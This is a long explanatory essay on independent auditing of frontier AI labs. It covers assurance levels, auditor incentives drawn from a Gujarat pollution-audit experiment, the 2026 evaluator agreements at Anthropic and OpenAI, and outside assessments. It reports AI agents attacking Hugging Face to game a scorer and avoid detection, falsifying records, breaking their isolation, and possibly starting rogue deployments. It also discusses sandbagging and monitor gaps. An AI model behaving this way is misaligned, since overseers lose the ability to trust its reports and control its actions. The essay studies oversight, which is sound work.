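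At AAL-1, an auditor can find obvious failures, such as a model that readily writes working attack code or a policy that contradicts the company's own documents. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they include it because it gives readers more than a company's self-assessment does. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

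The step to AAL-2 is probably the most important for readers today, because at that level the auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She can repeat some of the company's tests and find out whether it published only the favourable results. She is still much better able to find carelessness than fraud. At AAL-3, she could uncover most concealment, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay her.

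AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need it to verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

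### One claim at each level

Suppose a lab says, "This model did not act against instructions during internal use." Before checking this claim, the auditor and the lab have to agree on what it means. They might define a violation as any action that a user or a company rule had forbidden, and apply the claim to every internal use of the model from January to March. Suppose staff gave the model 100,000 tasks in those months.

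At AAL-1, the auditor could give the model 3,000 test tasks. If it broke instructions in none of them, she could be 95% confident that it breaks them in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind (3 ÷ 3,000). But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100 violations in the lab's 100,000 tasks. Her estimate also applies only if her tests resemble the work staff gave the model. For what happened between January and March, she would rely mainly on the company's written statement. She could report that she saw no violations in her tests and that the company says it knows of none.

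At AAL-2, she could look for past violations. Brundage and colleagues list samples of training and testing logs at this level, and for this claim she would also need logs of internal use. If the model had broken instructions in 20 of the 100,000 tasks and she read 2,000 records at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one violation (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). She could improve her chances by searching for suspicious actions, reading incident reports and asking staff whether the model had ever broken their instructions. She could also learn from interviewing the engineer that nine days of records had never reached the monitor. But if the company had not told her about one of the systems in which it used the model, she might never look there.

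At AAL-3, the auditor could use software to search all 100,000 records and have people review anything suspicious. She could also compare the computing power the company owns with the uses it has declared, to help find large undeclared uses. If she found no violations, readers would have good reason to believe the claim, unless the company had interfered with the monitoring.

At AAL-4, the auditors would have logs they can check for alterations and chips that report what they are running. The company would struggle to delete an embarrassing record or run a hidden copy of the model unnoticed. It would have to install these logs and chips before January, because auditors can't make old logs tamper-proof retroactively.

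Even with perfect records, someone has to recognise a violation. Suppose staff ask the model for secure code and it deliberately adds a subtle flaw. The logs would contain every line, but a reviewer could easily mistake the flaw for an ordinary bug. Better access cannot fully solve this problem, because recognising a violation depends on how well people can judge an AI model's behaviour.

### Is the science of evaluation too immature for audits?

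Sceptics can argue that nobody yet judges AI behaviour well enough to support an audit. Bommasani and colleagues write of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Brundage and colleagues also describe serious weaknesses in current methods. Test questions get into training data, and some tests do not measure what their designers think they measure. A model may also be capable of worse behaviour than testers find.

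An auditor who approves a model on this evidence might make people too confident in it. This already happens in financial auditing, where many people think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

The problem gets worse if a model can recognise that it is being tested. It might then follow instructions in tests but break them in use, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The calculation for AAL-1 assumed that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, an auditor could run three million such tests without finding a violation and still know little about how the model behaves when staff use it.

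Auditors can make tests more realistic, look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, and study records of real use. Studying these records is the most direct method, because they show what the model did when it had actual work to do. But they cover only situations that have already arisen, so they help little before a model is first used.

Supporters of audits can also reply that auditors do not need a mature science of evaluation to check a lab's conduct and records. Auditors can already find out whether the lab ran the tests that its safety framework promised, whether it reported all the results, and whether the chief executive saw them before approving the release. A model that recognises when it is being tested can't change those facts. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, imagine an auditor at AAL-2 confirming that a company followed its own release procedure.

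This reply justifies starting audits now, but only if auditors are careful about what they conclude. A lab can follow its procedure and still release a dangerous model if the procedure relies on poor tests. Inspectors of financial auditors have repeatedly found that a focus on procedure can lead auditors to miss deeper problems. An auditor who has checked only the lab's conduct should therefore say that the lab kept its promises, not that the model is safe.

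The objection that safety tests are too immature for audits also applies to the labs. If the available tests are too weak for an auditor to confirm that a model is safe, the lab can't rely on them to claim that it is. An auditor can still report that the evidence does not support the lab's claim, and if the board hears this before a release, it has time to delay the release.

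## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

An auditor who depends on a lab may hesitate to say that the evidence does not support the lab's safety claim. The lab may choose her, pay her, decide what she sees, edit her report and end the relationship. Any of these powers can make her report more favorable to the lab, even if nobody lies.

### How each power can bias a finding

Suppose a lab could hire any of five competent evaluators to measure how often its safety monitor catches harmful actions. The true figure is 90%, but the evaluators use different methods and would report 84%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 96%. If the lab chose one at random, the published figure would be right on average. If it chose the evaluator whose past results had been the most favourable, the published figure would probably be 96%. That evaluator would believe her figure, and the lab's managers might sincerely think they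 had hired the best person.

An auditor paid by the company she audits has a reason to read ambiguous evidence in its favor, especially if she hopes for more work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

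A lab's control over access can also distort a report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A report written after the first visit could have been honest and still missed something important.

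OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Changes of emphasis can greatly affect how readers interpret a result. For example, "the monitor missed about one harmful action in twelve" sounds like a warning, while "the monitor caught 92% of harmful actions" does not, although both report the same result.

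An evaluator may also soften a report because she knows the lab could end the relationship. METR and Redwood said that in deciding how to draft, edit and redact, they considered the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This motive was public-spirited, but it still favoured the lab. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

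An evaluator that depends on a lab can still criticize it. METR relies on Anthropic for access, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that this part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A few evaluators with strong reputations may be able to publish such findings safely, but it would be unwise to count on every evaluator to do so.

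### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reducing these biases comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

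The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

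Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
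- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

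The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old arrangement. For suspended particles, a type of air pollution, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit kept a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

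Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new terms. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed.

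Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reports. Pollution fell mostly in water discharged by the dirtiest plants, and the estimated drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

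The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally checked her work.

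According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, a funder of the study, Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012, with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. The regulator put it in place in January 2015 (3ie (2019)).

### What audits of AI labs lack

No AI lab has its auditor assigned at random, so an evaluator could still get work through a reputation for leniency. Evaluators are not paid from a central pool of fees or according to how accurate they turn out to be, and no second team routinely repeats a random sample of their checks.

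Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. A college in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, no instrument can settle the question. One solution is to create cases with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A lab's board could plant twenty harmless violations in the records an auditor is about to search, and pay her more if she finds most of them. If she found only twelve, readers would also learn that she had probably missed many of the real ones. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, so a high score would be weaker evidence of a thorough audit than a low score would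 be of a poor one.

The experiment is also a better guide to selection and payment than to access and editing. Gujarat's auditors could walk up to a plant's chimney, and their reports went straight to the regulator in a standard format. An AI evaluator could be randomly assigned and generously paid and still see only the records a lab chose to show her. She is also more likely to accept a narrow question and answer it accurately than to invent numbers, as Gujarat's auditors did.

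### The September pledges and the Forum's conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI labs bring outside evaluators inside their companies and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and promised "employee-like access". OpenAI added days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and labs to be able to protect sensitive information.

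The pledges left most of the details open. On 18 September, a group of researchers and evaluators tried to settle some of them in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence:** Labs should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them according to what they find. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
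- **Several viewpoints:** Each lab should embed more than one organisation and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without a filter and publish their findings and evidence. Labs may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators should have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
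- **Access:** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

The letter says conditions like these should become standard and enforceable. It gives AEF-1, the early standard for how assessors should work, as an example and links to early uses by METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models). Some signatories run or work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms, so the conditions should be examined closely, but most of the conditions would also help the public.

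The conditions deal directly with access, editing and retaliation. They do less about selection, because a lab could satisfy all five and still choose its evaluators. It could also pay them, as long as the money did not depend on their findings. Under the old system in Gujarat, even an auditor paid a flat fee would have wanted the plant to hire them again the following year.

### What Anthropic agreed

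Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

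On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have. It also described three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

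SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it needs approval rights over newer partners while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after this review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, even if neither of them intends it. The Forum's first condition rules out rewards that depend on findings, and a promotion that the lab decides after reading the findings comes close to such a reward.

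METR's terms are much stronger, but six people can read only a small part of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors regulators place in large banks, and Krell objected that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice. The comparison is also weak because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

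### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies had signed in September. Each assessor has a different task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
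- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour.

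Apollo will examine four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is close to the claim traced through the four assurance levels above. In the first stage, Apollo can see far more than outsiders normally do, including unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

The table compares Apollo's terms with the Forum's conditions and METR's terms at Anthropic. The details come from the Forum's letter, Apollo's statement as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and reports by Reuters, Boise State Public Radio, UA.News (*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*) and Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

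| | Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safety practices | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about covert subversion |
| Staff contact | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
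| Off-limits material | Sensitive data of customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | No approval needed | Two reports; information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
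| Redaction | For a limited time and for listed reasons | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it hides | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Under the rule about staff contact, if the engineer who found the monitoring gap worked at OpenAI and was not on the approved list, she could write to Apollo, but Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the gap with her. She therefore could not go around her manager confidentially. An approved colleague could tell Apollo about the gap, but Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo might establish it with the afternoon's test, if its access included the monitor. Otherwise, it could tell readers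 that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

The confirmation rule gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that an outsider is least able to get elsewhere. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misunderstand a system or repeat a rumour, but Apollo could address that risk by checking what employees tell it and stating how sure it is.

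### Does OpenAI's offer amount to employee-like access?

Critics argue that it does not. An employee can talk to any colleague, but Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff at all. None of them could read Slack, the messaging tool in which employees discuss their work. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI itself described METR's work as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Mother Jones is quoting OpenAI's own footnote here.)

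Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reported that he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to abandon it quietly. He also said embedded auditing would fail if OpenAI hired auditors "to do a specific job".

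His objection applies especially well to Goodfire. OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping a lab fix its models is useful, but it would be odd to count it as an independent check on the lab.

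OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

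Part of this reply is convincing. A narrow assessment can go deep, and METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches and experiments within the training run it is studying. That may reveal more than a shallow review of the whole company would. OpenAI also made these agreements though no law required it to.

But this reply does not show that OpenAI's terms meet Altman's promise. Employees' access lets them follow a problem from one system to another, which assessors with a fixed scope usually cannot do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that outside assessments "protect against blind spots", but an assessor is less likely to find a blind spot if OpenAI decides in advance where she may look. The argument about missing standards is also weakened because Anthropic's agreement with METR was already public when OpenAI announced its own terms.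 In a fair verdict, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

### Secrets that could reach rivals

Labs have a real reason to restrict evaluators. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors. METR now works inside both companies. A researcher who learns at one that a training method failed could save the other months of work with a careless remark, or by looking unsurprised when someone suggests avoiding that method.

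Outsiders could also steal what an evaluator holds. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident, but an organisation that holds several labs' secrets will attract more attempts.

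The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The contractor in the earlier example found that a lab was rewarding its model for passing the safety monitor's checks. A competitor might like to know about that method, and the public would need to know about it to understand why the monitor can't be trusted. If the lab redacted the method, the auditor could report only that she had a concern about training.

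Labs and evaluators have discussed two ways to protect labs' secrets, according to Reuters. The first is to have lab employees observe the evaluators as they work. This might prevent some leaks, but staff would be less candid with a colleague in the room. The second is to stop an evaluator from working inside two labs at once. This would protect secrets better, but few evaluators are qualified, and each would become more dependent on the one lab that had let it in. Evaluators would also find it harder to notice that one company had a safeguard that another lacked.

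A less damaging option is for an evaluator to send different people to each lab, keep their notes on the lab's own hardware, and make them wait before moving to another lab. A trusted reader can also judge whether a lab has redacted too much. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, reading the full version and assessing the redactions against four criteria. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely entirely on Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

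### Who should pay

Evaluators have usually depended on labs for more than fees. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early METR statement that AI companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. Such credits are worth money, and a lab can stop providing them. METR has since found other support. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for more than a hundred audits at the lowest assurance level, although METR will also spend it on research.

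An evaluator with that much committed money can afford to lose a lab's fee, which is the main advantage of philanthropy. Donors can also pay for work that no lab would commission. But donors have interests of their own. Some may own shares in AI companies, and others may expect to hear that AI is dangerous. Donors can also stop giving, whereas labs will need audits for as long as they train models. Evaluators should at least publish who funds them and what those donors own.

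Pooled fees would provide steadier money. Each lab would pay into a fund according to its size, and a separate body would assign and pay the auditors. If five labs each paid $4 million a year, the fund could afford several audits with continuous monitoring, and no evaluator would depend on a single lab for its income. The Gujarat experiment supports this idea, but the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a pool financed by the plants. Labs that financed a pool might jointly press for undemanding audits, since all of them would benefit. A lab that disliked a finding could also leave a voluntary pool. The law would therefore have to require labs to contribute, and someone other than the labs would have to appoint the fund's managers.

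Governments could pay for audits with taxes, and they have the power to insist on access. But public officials are not necessarily better inspectors. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution standards. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may also prefer not to hear bad news about it. Public money seems most useful for setting criteria and checking the auditors' work.

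Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The study of credit rating agencies suggests that it matters whether the customer wants a flattering answer or a correct one. But an insurer of an AI lab can lose no more than its policy limit. If it has insured the lab for $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst cases. It might also keep its findings private. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of ordinary harms, such as data leaks or faulty advice, than for audits of catastrophic ones.

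A compulsory pool looks like the best way to pay for routine audits, with philanthropy funding work on the questions those audits leave out. The pool would take time to set up and would not by itself give auditors the access they need. Back-checks could begin much sooner. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different task, so none is checking another's work. It could ask Transluce to repeat a random fifth of METR's searches in the company's training run, and let both publish the results.

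## What outside assessments of AI labs have found

Outside assessors had been working with AI labs for years before the agreements of autumn 2026. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations done in partnership with labs since March 2023, most of which measured what a new model could do. In 2026, METR and a few other groups also began to check labs' arguments about safety and to investigate what labs' agents had done. These groups found things the labs had not published, although the labs largely decided what the groups could examine.

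### A survey of sixteen employees

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. One worry is that a model able to do AI research by itself could greatly speed up AI progress. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

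METR began its review on 6 March and gave Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card, a public document about its testing, that five people's survey answers had at first implied more risk and that it had followed up with them. METR warned that following up with only those five could have biased the results. For the review, Anthropic also shared the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and an internal review of the report. It told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

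The wording of the question was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Even 16 straightforward answers therefore could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science in months of public use. METR had reached a similar verdict in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It agreed the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident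 if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

METR says it lacks the expertise to judge chemical and biological risks, which SecureBio has reviewed for Anthropic. SecureBio has a policy of telling readers when its access was too limited to assess a risk, and it refuses funding that depends on its results. *Review of the CB risk determination* critiques Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It cites SecureBio's report to show that an outside assessor needs at least all the non-public data behind the lab's judgement and answers to follow-up questions.

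The critique agrees, from public evidence alone, that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks for the model. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human testing, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A second opinion would have been very useful because so few people were making such subjective judgements.

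### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

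METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to become better at this within months. METR published the report on 19 May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months later. OpenAI had launched those agents itself for an evaluation, so the attack differed somewhat from what METR had described, but it showed that agents could do a great deal inside a lab before anyone stopped them.

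The companies joined voluntarily, and METR let them withdraw silently at any time before they approved the release of their information. Four companies finished, and readers cannot know whether any others started. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected the report. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

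### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks scored automatically. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

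The investigators relied mainly on a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have missed agents that behaved differently. For the third visit, OpenAI added a larger set chosen by a simpler rule, which was meant to include every agent that had used the board. To test its completeness, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors can add this kind of random check, which is much stronger evidence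 than a lab's assurance that it has handed over everything.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in ExploitGym, so they looked for a way to cheat. They worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers and would fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

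This changed the public account of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A lab that believed this might guard its answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to avoid being caught.

Some agents also tried to falsify records that investigators would later rely on, and the investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious experiments, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, the investigators could not rule out that some agents had edited other records without being detected. Auditors of AI labs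 may therefore need the tamper-proof logs of the highest assurance level sooner than its proposers expected.

### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several others:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
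- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were any good.

METR had included the first three in a proposal for investigating such incidents that it published the day before the agreement.

The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the attack to see how it behaved under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt.

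The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although it had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's plainly deceptive act in a way that METR found substantially misleading. METR asked a second copy to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have been too harsh. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

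Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR back. This reader asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. A third replied that the report was limited but much better than only the company's account.

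The third reader is right about the agents' behaviour, where the investigators had most of the evidence and corrected an important mistake. But the investigation hardly examined OpenAI's own conduct, and the critics are right about that. The most telling public fact about that conduct comes from a report OpenAI published the same day as METR's. It disclosed that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff had decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's agreement covered that date, but not whether the staff's decision was reasonable.

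### Deep access with little to publish

METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to examine the company's internal safeguards. The researchers found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, according to CNA. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

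OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The table compares these terms with those of METR's other assessments.

| Assessment | What the lab could do | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's chapter on automated research | Redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether | Whether there were any (there were none) |
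| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently before approving any; it could not veto the report | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Redact any non-public information | Whether they removed anything important to its conclusions |
| Pilot inside OpenAI | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |

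OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of its safeguards private, but it is less clear why METR and Redwood could not say on their own that OpenAI had redacted something. Readers could have used that disclosure to judge how far to trust the summary, and it would have given attackers almost no help. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Did the assessments change any decisions?

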